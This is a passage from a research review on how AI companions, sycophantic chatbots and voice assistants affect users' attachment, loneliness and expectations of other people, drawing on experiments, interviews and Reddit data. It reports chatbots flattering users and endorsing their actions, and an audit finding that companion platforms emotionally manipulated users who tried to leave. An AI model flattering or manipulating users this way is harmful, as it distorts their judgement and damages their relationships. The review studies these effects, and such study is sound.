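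De Freitas instead argues that companions meet all four criteria for an attachment figure, someone people try to stay close to, are distressed to lose, and use as a safe haven and a secure base. In one study, Replika users talked to it every day, often before bed or during lunch, and some kept it open while they worked. In another, users felt closer to Replika than to anyone in their lives except a family member. Other users have grieved when an update changed their companion. He calls companions "hyper attachment objects" because they respond, seem to empathise, approve, don't judge and are nearly always available, a combination that no pet, celebrity or human partner offers. ChatGPT users in a similar study ranked it below every human relationship, so his argument fits dedicated companions better than assistants.

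Even if he is right, attachment is not a sign of illness. Ruth's bond with her sister could meet the same four criteria, and nobody would treat her for it. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, concludes that the available evidence does not establish emotional dependency on companions as a clinical disorder. His argument is compatible with that conclusion, but it conflicts with the view of researchers who take signs of attachment as evidence of addiction.

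Many questionnaires make it easy to mistake attachment for addiction. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, covers eight studies of psychological and emotional dependence. Only three treated dependence as an emotional bond. The other five also studied attachment but used ideas from addiction research. On a questionnaire based on those ideas, a person who misses a companion when it is unavailable could score as having withdrawal symptoms, even though missing a friend would not count as a symptom.

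Some scales also mix emotional and practical reliance, as *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* points out. A programmer who can't finish a day's work without ChatGPT and a widower who can't get through an evening without Replika might get the same score, though they would need different help and the programmer may need none. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* cautions against automatically treating a high dependence score as a sign of addiction or harm.

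It is hard to write survey questions that measure only dependence. In *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) surveyed 666 companion users in China and measured dependence with six items, including difficulty controlling use, distress and neglect of contact with people. Users who found their companion more humanlike scored higher (coefficient 0.385), and so did those whose psychological needs it satisfied (0.317). But one of the six items was about feeling understood by the companion, which is similar to what the other two scales measured, so some of the correlation may come from asking similar questions twice. Liu and colleagues renamed their measure from "pathological" to "problematic" dependence and set no threshold for a disorder.

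The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes assessing how well people adapt rather than how strongly they are attached. For example, two users might love their companions equally, but when the service closes, one is sad for two weeks and then sees more of her brother, while the other is still too distressed to work months later. The editorial calls the second case AI attachment dysregulation and presents it as a hypothesis, not an established syndrome. The idea would be useful if inflexibility predicted lasting trouble better than the strength of the bond or general reliance on AI does. Researchers could test this by measuring all three before a planned shutdown.

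The British trial gives limited support to the comparison with addiction. Kirk and colleagues note that larger doses of a drug usually deepen dependence, whereas participants resisted the warmest chatbot. They think a better comparison is with activities that crowd out healthier ones. They do not report whether participants tried and failed to cut down or neglected their duties, and without such evidence it is hard to tell an addiction from a strong attachment or a habit.

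Suppose Ruth decides in October to use her companion only at weekends. If she keeps to this but misses the chats, she was attached. "Addiction" becomes a more reasonable word if she breaks the rule night after night and starts making mistakes in her clients' accounts. Even then, the product might be partly at fault. De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when people tried to leave. These tactics made people in a general sample stay longer.

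## Whether users come to expect different things of other people

An AI companion could change what Ruth expects of her friends even if she could easily stop using it. Researchers can test whether chatbots cause changes like her new impatience with slow replies by giving people different chatbots and then asking about the other people in their lives.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments of this kind, with 3,075 adults in the United States. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warmer chatbots also flattered people more, so that trial could not separate warmth from agreement. To isolate the effect of agreement, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues built all their chatbots from one model, GPT-4o, and gave them the same instructions about tone. The sycophantic chatbot supported whatever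 the user thought, while the neutral one set out several points of view without taking sides. Because language models tend to flatter users without being asked, a second step removed any remaining praise or agreement from the neutral chatbot's answers. The last two experiments added a challenging chatbot, which questioned users' views and offered counterarguments.

### What people want from friends and what flattery supplies

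In the first experiment, 228 people described a personal situation they wanted advice about. They then rated how important various kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI. People wanted far more emotional support (understanding and care) from a person than from an AI (d = 0.77). They also wanted more esteem support, such as validation and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64), and somewhat more certainty about what to do next (d = 0.29). They valued practical advice and new perspectives about equally from either.

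In the second experiment, 391 people discussed their situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot and rated the support they received. The sycophantic chatbot scored higher on emotional support (0.54), esteem support (0.73) and certainty (0.39), but not on information. So it gave people more of what they mainly look for in friends. The experiment doesn't show that the chatbot was as good as a friend, because no one rated a conversation with a friend.

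### How much effort a friend seems likely to take

The third experiment tested expectations directly. The 592 participants each named a friend, partner or relative they would normally go to for advice, then discussed their situation with one of the two chatbots. Afterwards they predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make the person understand them (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the matter enough (d = 0.26). Both differences were a little larger when the chosen person was a friend or relative than when it was a romantic partner.

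The friends had done nothing in the meantime to make talking to them seem harder, so the chatbots must have caused the difference, but it is not clear which one did. Talking to a chatbot that agrees with everything they say may make people see a friend as slow to understand. Or the neutral chatbot may have made the coming conversation seem easier, because discussing several sides of the problem left people better prepared to explain it. A comparison group that talked to no chatbot would have helped to settle this.

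People also made their predictions within minutes of the chat, and the researchers did not check whether they went on to have the conversation. Ruth might expect a tiring evening with her sister and then find that her sister understands at once. But she may never have that conversation if she feels she has talked about the problem enough.

### Three weeks of advice

The fourth experiment lasted three weeks. The researchers recruited a sample of 1,400 people that matched the US census on age, gender and ethnicity, and randomly assigned them to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot or to a group with no chatbot. The analysis covers 1,364 of them. Chatbot users had four conversations a week, with no memory carried over from one to the next. They chose from 16 topics, all involving possibly unwise behavior, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The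 researchers picked these topics because approval could do harm, so flattery may matter less in ordinary conversation.

The table compares people who used the sycophantic chatbot with people who used the neutral one.

| Outcome | With the sycophantic chatbot | Size of difference (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the chatbot as advisers | Weaker | 0.19 | Yes |
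| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | Lower | 0.20 | Yes |
| How much more understood people felt by others than by the chatbot | Smaller gap | 0.25 | Yes |
| Time spent with others | About the same | 0.03 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | About the same | 0.08 | No |
| Intellectual humility | About the same | 0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | About the same | 0.06 | No |

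On a seven-point scale, the preference for friends and family as advisers was 0.37 points weaker in the sycophantic group. According to the abstract, these users became "nearly as likely" to seek personal advice from the AI as from people close to them, so they still leaned towards people. Feeling understood by the chatbot accounted for 59% of the difference, finding the conversations helpful for 48% and feeling good afterwards for 34%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the reasons overlap. Feeling more certain did not explain the difference.

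The shift in advice-seeking came early and held for the rest of the three weeks, so it was more than a first impression but not a good example of slow change. People's sense that their chatbot understood them did grow over time in both groups, and faster in the sycophantic one. In the British trial it fell over the month, especially with the warmer chatbots. Perhaps a chatbot that claims to have feelings becomes less convincing with time, unlike one that takes the user's side on a new problem each time. But the trials also differed in other ways, including the topics people discussed.

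### Why people were less satisfied with their social lives

Both groups were fairly satisfied with their social interactions. The average rating was 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and slightly higher, at 5.70, in the neutral group.

Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the difference in satisfaction to users comparing their friends with the chatbot. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by their chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, mainly because that group felt more understood by its chatbot. Statistically, the smaller gap accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction, whereas feeling understood by the chatbot did not explain it on its own. If the researchers are right, users became less satisfied with their friends even though the friends treated them no worse.

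That explanation is plausible, but the analysis supports it only weakly, because the researchers could not randomly assign how understood people felt. Someone who has a bad week with her husband will feel less understood by people and less satisfied with her social life, even if she never compares him with a chatbot.

The drop in satisfaction also needs confirmation, because the researchers had listed it in advance only as an exploratory measure. Of their four primary outcomes, only the preference for human advice clearly changed. Feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and self-flattery did not. People in the sycophantic group showed a slight tendency to rate themselves above the particular people in their lives, but this could easily be chance.

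The result also doesn't show that people were less satisfied than they would have been without a chatbot. Flattery lowered satisfaction if people with no chatbot would have averaged 5.7, but if they would have averaged 5.5, flattery made no difference and the neutral chatbot raised satisfaction, perhaps by helping people see a quarrel from the other side. The trial included a group with no chatbot, but the article's main text gives no results for it. That group answered only the first and last surveys and had no tasks in between, so even a full comparison would mix the effect of the chatbot with the effect of thinking about one's problems 12 times in three weeks.

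The primary outcomes changed no more among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI than among others. This is evidence against the idea that flattery mainly affects isolated or gullible people, though detecting differences between subgroups takes many more participants than detecting an overall effect.

### Which chatbot people choose

In the fifth experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, labelled only A, B and C, and then picked the one they most wanted to go on talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was picked by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that its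 advice was the most objective.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users pick a chatbot's style probably won't protect them from flattery. But each conversation in their study lasted only three exchanges, and early preferences can fade, as they did in the British trial. Even after three exchanges, almost half of the participants preferred a chatbot that did not simply agree with them.

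### Whether flattering advice makes relationships worse

Ibrahim and colleagues describe the drop in satisfaction as a change in perception rather than behaviour, because people in the sycophantic group spent as much time with others as before. But that time may have become less enjoyable. If a chatbot tells Ruth that she was right to refuse her sister a favour, and she repeats this to her sister, their next lunch may be worse even if Ruth expects no more of her sister than before. The researchers found that the sycophantic chatbot gave more self-focused advice that was less considerate of others than the other chatbots did, and that its users were more inclined to act on what it told them.

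Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) present evidence in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that one conversation with a chatbot can affect how people handle a quarrel. They compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those whose actions were endorsed rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were half a point less willing to make amends, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to return to it.

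In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. A warm, humanlike tone made no detectable difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. Telling them that an AI rather than a person had written the reply made no difference either, although they trusted the AI less. Labelling replies as AI-written may therefore do little to protect people's judgement, even if it lowers their trust.

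Part of this effect may come from criticism rather than flattery. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot, partly because people often took neutral answers as implied approval. A chatbot that tells people they behaved badly could make them more willing to apologise than they would otherwise be. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with their neutral one. One conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not lead people to blame the other person more or to consider that person's perspective less. The two teams asked different questions, so their results do not directly conflict, but they suggest that the size of the effect depends on what researchers compare flattery with.

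Flattering advice can harm a relationship only if people act on it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked a representative British sample of 2,302 people to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Even when the stakes were highest, more than 60% said they had followed it. The overall share rose slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%, when the researchers gave the chatbot information about the user.

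These figures probably overstate the chatbot's influence. In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, so some people may have been counting something as minor as trying a new recipe. People may also have reported following advice they would have acted on anyway. The researchers did not observe what anyone did. After two to three weeks, the people who had discussed personal problems were no better off than those who had talked about hobbies.

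Studies of actual decisions have sometimes found no such influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided on a real donation after discussing it with a chatbot, another person or nobody. They found the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the groups. The quality of the argument also seems to matter. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly. People may still follow a chatbot that takes their side in a personal dispute, because someone who has just quarrelled with her sister has more reason to want a particular answer than someone deciding on a donation.

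### Getting used to giving orders

Chatbots could also raise expectations simply by doing as they are told. In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that people who get used to giving a machine curt instructions may carry the habit over to other people, an effect they call norm leakage.

The best evidence cited is a set of experiments by Tey and colleagues in which 1,261 people worked with the same GPT-4 model. Some knew it was an AI, and others thought it was a person called Alex. Those who knew it was an AI used more demanding language and afterwards judged an unrelated person's work more harshly (d = 0.24). Because everyone used the same model, the difference began with what people believed about their partner rather than with the chatbot's design.

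Expectations can fall in the same way. Gu and colleagues also describe a study by Harrell and Traeger in which people cooperated less with humans after playing an economic game with uncooperative bots. Most of these experiments measured people's behaviour soon after contact with an AI, so they can't show whether the effects last. Gu and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that some people may instead practise patience with a chatbot.

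### Sixteen young adults in romances with AI

Experiments with assigned chatbots provide little evidence about people who choose a companion and stay with it. In spring and summer 2026, Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI when they were 18 to 25 (*The Arc of Artificial Romance*, 2026). Twelve also reviewed their chats and annotated screenshots of important moments, and one shared the full record. Some of the relationships had lasted about a month and others more than a year, and ten were ongoing.

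Several people said the AI had shown them how a partner should treat them. A 20-year-old woman turned to Character.AI after breaking up with a boyfriend who never listened. The chatbot listened, and she decided to look for a man who would too. She also learned to say at once when something upset her, instead of keeping quiet until she exploded. A 24-year-old man's former girlfriend had disliked him talking to anyone else. His ChatGPT companion encouraged him to live his own life, and he thinks it made him "a better boyfriend for the future". A 21-year-old woman called her summer with Replika "a trial run". It kept telling her she was funny and should talk to people, and she says she made many friends at college as a result.

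Other users thought less of people when they compared them with AI. A 19-year-old man described Grok as "the perfect model" and said he now noticed other people's faults immediately. A 23-year-old woman had become less interested in talking to her boyfriend, but she did not see this as a big problem.

Some people described both kinds of change. A 22-year-old man realised he wanted a partner who could comfort him, which his mother had never been able to do. He also wished she would be "a little more obedient", though he knew this was unrealistic. A woman whose character on Character.AI was possessive learned to watch out for possessive men. The character was also a multimillionaire with a sports car, and for a time she thought such men might be easy to find. Another woman said she had become more patient when people lashed out at her, but that after so much validation she found it harder to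 comfort anyone else.

Chen and Hiniker warn against treating these accounts as evidence of cause and effect. They recruited people who were willing to talk about their romances, and much of what those people described had happened months earlier. The accounts may also depend on whether the romance had ended. Both of the people quoted as losing interest in human partners were still with their companions, while four of the six whose romances had ended said they had learned something useful about dealing with people. Sixteen interviews are too few to show whether the loss of interest fades when the romance ends or whether people who got on better with others were more likely to leave their companions.

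### When a higher expectation is an improvement

Ruth now expects her friend to ask about her life and to answer the same day. The first expectation seems like an improvement, because any friend can ask, Ruth can ask in return, and a friend who never asks may not be much of a friend. The second is harder to defend, because whether her friend can answer the same day depends on the friend's job, children and health, and Ruth could not promise to do it herself. If she insists on it, she may lose someone who would have sat with her in hospital.

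A higher expectation of other people is an improvement when a decent person with needs of their own could meet it, when whoever holds it is willing to meet it too, and when it leads them away from people who treat them badly. Wanting a boyfriend who listens satisfies all three conditions. Wanting an obedient girlfriend does not, because a person, unlike a chatbot, shouldn't give up her own wishes. Some expectations are reasonable only up to a point. It is reasonable to want comfort from a partner after a hard day, but not every night from someone who has had a hard day too.

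Users can also come to expect less of other people, a loss that may look like tolerance. One of the women Chen and Hiniker interviewed, a 20-year-old who had spent more than a year with an AI on the Chinese app Maoxiang, said she could probably accept whatever marriage her family arranged, even one without love, because she had already experienced an ideal relationship. She also said she would probably complain less about her husband than most people do. In a satisfaction survey, her fewer complaints might appear to be a benefit of the companion.

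The three-week trial cannot show whether a drop in satisfaction is an improvement or a loss. A woman's score might fall from 6 to 5 because she has noticed that her husband never asks about her day, or because she has started to resent him for being tired. In the first case she may have gained something, but the score would be the same. If chatbots mainly helped people notice bad treatment, satisfaction should fall most among those whose friends and partners treat them badly. The trial measured how strong people's social networks were, but a large circle of friends can include unkind ones. The researchers also report comparisons between people with stronger and weaker networks only for their primary outcomes, which did not include satisfaction.

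Interviews provide better evidence on this point, but they include only the user's account. One man thinks he will be a better boyfriend, but he has not yet had a girlfriend who could confirm it. A woman finds it harder to comfort people, and only her friends could say how much she has changed.

To tell whether companions improve users' standards or make them less tolerant of good friends, a study could ask people about specific expectations before they start using a companion and again a year later. These could include how soon a friend should reply, how often a partner may disagree, and how much the user should do in return. The study would also ask a friend or partner some of the same questions, and record which relationships had ended and how those people had treated the user. If users had mostly left people who belittled them, and their remaining friends found them better company, their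 standards would have improved. If they had mostly dropped friends who were kind but slow to reply, they would have lost good friendships because of the companion, and a satisfaction score would not measure that loss.

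## How voice assistants have changed habits at home

Many people had voice assistants such as Alexa at home years before ChatGPT existed, so studying these users could in principle show how years of talking to a machine affect people. But few studies have followed the same users for more than a month or two, and most of those that did involved small groups of older adults. The existing longitudinal datasets on older people's use of AI tools are tiny, though Berlinger (2026) slightly overstates the gap in *Building a Companion* by writing that such datasets "do not yet exist".

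### How use settles into routines

Early studies found that people's interest in voice assistants often faded. Pradhan, Lazar and Findlater (2020), in *Use of Intelligent Voice Assistants by Older Adults with Low Technology Use*, put Amazon speakers in the homes of seven older adults for three weeks, and some uses declined, including music and reminders. Trajkova and colleagues studied residents of a care community who had owned an assistant for a year. Many had given it up or kept it mainly for alarms, because they found a phone easier for music and the weather.

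In *Studying Exploration & Long-Term Use of Voice Assistants by Older Adults*, Upadhyay, Heung and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten residents of an American assisted-living community who had used Alexa for at least a year. Their average age was 78, and all of them said they used it every day. One man spent the first hour of his morning on the crossword, asking Alexa for spellings, and then shaved to soft music before breakfast. Residents also stopped using features that annoyed them. One woman cancelled the announcements of community activities, which came every 15 minutes.

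The two groups of residents probably differed because of how the researchers chose them. Upadhyay and colleagues looked for people who had used Alexa for a year, so they could not show how many other residents had stopped using it. They interviewed each person once, by phone, and had no usage logs. The interviews took place in late 2020, when pandemic restrictions kept residents in their rooms and may have made Alexa more welcome than usual.

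People in other homes used voice assistants for similar things. In *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024) placed Alexa speakers in 15 older adults' homes for four weeks, with a device that recorded what people said to the speakers. Of the 2,552 exchanges, 63% were for music, radio, reminders, timers, the weather or answers to questions. About 7% were greetings or thanks.

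Grigorovich, Harris and colleagues (2026) have so far reported only the first month of their six-month study of 20 older adults, *Exploring integration and use of voice assistants with older adults over time*. Participants used a Google device mostly for entertainment, reminders and weather forecasts. A few people used it far more than the rest, so the averages are a poor guide to typical use.

### Nine months with one user

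The most detailed long-term record covers one person. Senette (2026), in *Interacting with Alexa*, followed an Italian woman with Down syndrome who used Alexa at home for nine months, and combined the device's logs with audio recordings and observations. In most months she spoke to Alexa about 600 to 850 times, mainly to play music or control the device, and most often around midday and in the early evening. Social remarks such as greetings and small talk made up 10% to 16% of her interactions each month, and this share did not rise significantly.

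Senette's study is the best example of a habit that became fixed without a measured growth in attachment, but the evidence that attachment did not grow is weak. With only nine monthly figures, the correlation between time and social talk would have had to be roughly 0.7 to reach significance. It was 0.38, so the study could have missed a moderate rise in social talk.

The observations also suggest that the woman was somewhat attached to Alexa. After the first weeks or months, she began to say good morning and goodnight to it and ask how it was, mostly when she was alone. She called it "my Alexa" and worried that relatives who used it might change its preferences. The amount of social talk is a poor measure of attachment, since people can greet someone every day for years without growing fonder of them.

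Someone switched the device off for one August, and the woman used it more in September than in any other month. She may have missed it, or it may have seemed new again. Counts of requests can't show which explanation is right, but a weekly question about missing the device, like the one Kirk and colleagues asked about chatbots, might have shown it.

Suppose Ruth also has a smart speaker in her kitchen, and for three years she has asked it for the weather while she fills the kettle. When it breaks, she still asks it for a few mornings, then starts looking out of the window instead and forgets about it. Her habit was strong, but it was prompted by filling the kettle more than by any feeling for the speaker. If her chatbot closed down, she might miss it for months, even if she had been using it for no longer than the speaker.

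### From friend to machine, and back

Some people treat an assistant as someone to talk to at first and later as a tool. Mahmood and colleagues describe earlier research in which older adults first spoke to assistants conversationally, then reluctantly switched to set commands because the devices could not remember what had just been said. One resident whom Upadhyay and colleagues interviewed dealt with Alexa's confused answers by reminding himself that "it's only a technology". A woman in the same community called Alexa her friend and said that it "listens better than our kids".

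The woman in Senette's study moved in the opposite direction, starting with commands and only later trying to have conversations. Alexa's limits frustrated her most when she tried to converse. After asking what was on television that evening, for example, she would ask why a certain programme wasn't listed, and Alexa would not understand. She also adapted to the device, repeating about 20% of failed commands early on but less than 10% by the end. Mahmood and colleagues found no such progress over four weeks, during which about a quarter of all exchanges failed.

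Users may have become less attached to older assistants because those assistants were bad at conversation. If so, their experience is a poor guide to what will happen with assistants that can remember and reply.

### Relying on a device to remember

Reminders had the clearest effect on what the woman in Senette's study did. Alexa reminded her to do things such as take her medicine or put on her glasses before going out, and she followed 1,280 of 1,350 reminders (95%). She took her medicine after all 270 reminders to do so. Before that, when her caregiver reminded her, she took it only an estimated half of the time. She may also have been more careful because she knew someone was studying her.

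She may have come to rely on Alexa's medicine reminders without being attached to Alexa, as a person can rely on an alarm clock they dislike. The August break could have shown whether she relied on the reminders, but Senette's figures cover only the reminders Alexa gave, not how often she took her medicine without them.

In studies of 26 older adults with mild cognitive impairment, each paired with a carer, the carers usually set up the voice assistant's reminders and calendar entries. Some carers felt relieved when these worked. Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues (2026) look back on these studies in *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents*. Each pair had a commercial assistant at home for ten weeks, and the researchers analysed 9,328 logged interactions and interviewed every pair at the end.

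Seven of the pairs tried a medication reminder system for 20 weeks. About 38% of the interactions came from misunderstandings, such as when a user thought they had already taken a pill and asked the assistant whether it was sure. Heavy use can therefore mean that a device is failing, and a researcher who only counted interactions might mistake it for enthusiasm or dependence.

A spoken reminder can also replace a brief conversation with someone. A daughter who no longer has to ask her father about his pills might call him less often, or she might call just as often and talk about something nicer. Researchers can't tell from device logs which happens.

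### Company and loneliness

ElliQ is a tabletop robot designed as a companion for older people. It starts conversations and suggests activities. In *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024) report a survey answered by 173 of 278 users, who had used the robot for about seven months on average. Of these, 80% agreed that they felt less lonely when ElliQ was with them, and 56% agreed that it helped them connect with other people. In earlier tests, many people who had kept the robot for at least six months considered it a friend.

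These results are encouraging but probably too favourable. Some of the authors work for ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics, and the robot presented the survey, which may have made criticism feel rude. People who answered had used the robot on more days than those who didn't. The survey had no control group, and people who feel less lonely while the robot is there may not be less lonely overall.

ICAA's *ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023) is a trade notice about a New York State pilot with more than 800 people. According to Broadbent and colleagues, the 95% comes from 107 people who had kept the ElliQ robot for at least 30 days. They give no loneliness scores from before and after, so the figure may mean that 95% of these users felt less lonely, which is a much weaker result than a 95% fall in loneliness.

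A randomised trial in Japan provides better evidence, though not about AI. Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, studied lonely people aged 65 or over who lived alone in or near Tokyo. They gave half of them a small talking robot, BOCCO emo, for four weeks and gave the other half nothing. Among the 68 people who finished, loneliness fell by 3.1 points more in the robot group (95% interval 0.4 to 5.9) on a scale from 20 to 80. That is about 0.28 standard deviations, and less than half the seven-point difference the researchers had considered meaningful when planning the trial.

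Human operators wrote most of the robot's side of these conversations, and relatives could also send messages through it. The trial therefore tested regular contact with people through a machine, and its result fits the Canadian finding that texting a fellow student reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot. Participants saw or phoned friends and family about 37 times a month before and after the trial, with almost no difference between the groups. But the uncertainty interval for that difference ran from about eight fewer contacts a month to eight more, so the trial could have missed a drop in contact of about a fifth.

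Studies of ordinary smart speakers and loneliness are smaller still. In *The Impact of Interaction Time and Verbal Engagement with Personal Voice Assistants*, Yan, Johnson and Jones (2024) gave Alexa to 15 people aged 75 or over who lived alone, asked them to use it at least five times a day for four weeks, and measured their loneliness before and after. Because everyone received a device, any fall in loneliness could have had other causes. In De Freitas's week-long experiment, loneliness fell even among people who only answered the survey.

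### Assistants rebuilt on language models

Adding a language model to a speaker does not guarantee that people will talk to it more. Halfway through their study, Mahmood and colleagues let participants use ChatGPT through Alexa. Over the remaining two weeks, the 15 households had only 64 exchanges with it in total.

In a newer, early-stage study, Zubatiy and colleagues have put Robin, an assistant that runs on a language model, into the apartments of older people who live independently in an assisted-living community. Robin checks in twice a day at times the residents choose. Some conversations last more than five minutes, whereas people usually gave the older devices a single command. Residents may also expect more of Robin. A former English teacher said that it discussed her book like "a student who used SparkNotes", a brand of study guides.

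The study has not yet shown how Robin affects loneliness or dependence. *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people* (Satake, 2026) describes another project, which tried out a robot of this kind in Britain and Japan. That project assessed whether older people found the robot acceptable, but not whether it worked.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a good result. In their earlier studies, Zubatiy and colleagues took it as a sign of success when people spoke to the assistant as a being rather than a machine. Kirk and colleagues treated a similar change in chatbot users as a sign of attachment that might cause harm.

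### Whether children speak to people as they speak to devices

Smart speakers can reward people for being curt. In the study by Mahmood and colleagues, older adults often tried to silence a ringing reminder with "Thank you" or "I got it", but it kept ringing until they said something like "Stop". Many parents worry that children will learn to talk to people just as curtly.

*Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (Hiniker, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether children would use a habit learned from an agent when talking to people. An animated character on a tablet, controlled by a hidden researcher, taught 22 children aged five to ten to say "bungo" to make it speak faster. The children then talked to a second character, to a parent and to an unfamiliar researcher, each of whom sometimes slowed their speech. Parents slowed their speech again at home, usually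 within a day.

| Who slowed down | Children who said "bungo" |
|---|---|
| A second character | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| A parent in the laboratory | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| A parent at home | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| An unfamiliar researcher | 4 of 22 (18%) |

The children easily learned the word "bungo", but they did not treat people like machines. Most of those who said it to a parent did so playfully, and several parents described it as a private joke. When the researcher spoke slowly, most children waited politely for the sentence to end. But "bungo" was new and harmless, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a child gets used to giving orders. Hiniker told the University of Washington (2021) that talking to assistants might still subtly influence children's choice of words or tone with other people.

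Later research has mostly looked at how children speak to the machines themselves. In an experiment reported by Science in Poland, 251 children aged 7 to 12 briefly interacted with a humanoid robot and treated it politely whether it was polite or gave commands. In Californian research covered in Speech Technology's *Not-So-Natural Language* (2024), adults and children spoke more slowly and at a higher pitch to a device than to a person, and the children raised their pitch more. This suggests that children keep a separate way of talking for machines, which might protect their manners with people. The researchers did not follow the children over years of using a voice assistant at home, so these experiments do not show whether the two ways of talking stay separate.

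## How long-term users describe their own change and respond to losing a companion

Few researchers have followed companion users for years, but many users have left a dated record of themselves on Reddit. They posted there about work, films and breakups before they ever mentioned a companion, and they went on posting afterwards. Researchers can compare the two periods without relying on anyone's memory.

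### Two years of Reddit posts

For *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yunhao Yuan, Talayeh Aledavood and their colleagues looked for people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" on the main Replika forum between January 2023 and February 2025. They collected everything each person wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post in any Replika forum. They did the same for three comparison groups: people who posted in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini; people who posted about Alexa or Google Assistant; and people who posted about films or cute animals but not about AI.

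Replika users differed from other Reddit users to begin with, so the researchers used the first year's posts to estimate how likely each person was to become a Replika user. The estimate was based on how often people posted, which words they used and how lonely or depressed they sounded. The researchers then compared people with nearly the same estimated likelihood, a method called matching. This left 1,984 Replika users and between 5,657 and 6,770 people in each comparison group.

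Matching balances only what researchers can measure. To remove other lasting differences between the groups, Yuan and his co-authors used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (Replika users after − Replika users before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose 4% of Replika users' posts sound lonely in the first year and 5% in the second, while the comparison group's share rises from 3% to 3.5%. The users' share rose by half a percentage point more, and that difference is the estimated effect. The first-year gap between the groups doesn't affect the estimate, because the method compares only how much each group changed. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had used Replika.

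The table shows, in percentage points, how much more the Replika users' language changed than each comparison group's. All the differences were statistically significant.

| Language | Compared with chatbot users | Compared with voice assistant users | Compared with people who did not post about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal focus (share of words) | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Loneliness (share of posts) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
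| Depression (share of posts) | 1.28 | 1.83 | 1.67 |
| Suicidal thoughts (share of posts) | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

Replika users came to write more about relationships, but they also sounded lonelier, more depressed and more suicidal than similar people. Aalto University describes the study as one of the first causal, long-term examinations of AI companions, but the paper states that its observational design cannot establish true causality.

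Much of the gap in lonely language seems to come from declines in the comparison groups. On the researchers' measure of average change, lonely language barely rose among Replika users (0.03) but fell in all three other groups (by 0.30 to 0.47). Matching could have caused some of this. If people on a film forum rarely write about loneliness, those matched to lonely Replika users may have been having an unusually bad year, and many of them would feel better a year later anyway. Replika users who had been lonely for longer would not recover in the same way, so Replika would look harmful even if it had no effect.

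Another problem is that the starting dates are based on people's first posts in a Replika forum, and some may have used the app for months before they posted. The search for users also began a month before Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, a change that upset many users. If people joined a forum to protest, the effects of that loss would be counted as effects of using Replika. The comparison groups can't correct for this, because nothing similar had happened to them.

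The researchers used software trained on posts from forums about loneliness, depression and suicide to classify the language of each post. It was right about 90% of the time in tests, which is less reliable than it seems when the language being detected is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 posts express loneliness. Software that is right about 90% of both kinds will flag 18 of those 20, along with 98 of the other 980, so most of the posts it flags will not express loneliness. A change over time can still show up if the error rates stay constant. But they may shift when people start writing about a companion, because people may mention loneliness only to explain why they have one. A post about what "my Replika" said last night could also raise the score for interpersonal focus as easily as a post about a friend.

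Even accurate software would measure only what people choose to write. Someone who gets used to confiding in Replika may become more open on Reddit too, and so sound lonelier without feeling it. The study is reasonable evidence that Replika users, as a group, did not come to sound less lonely in their writing, but much weaker evidence that Replika made them worse.

### From tool to friend, and sometimes back

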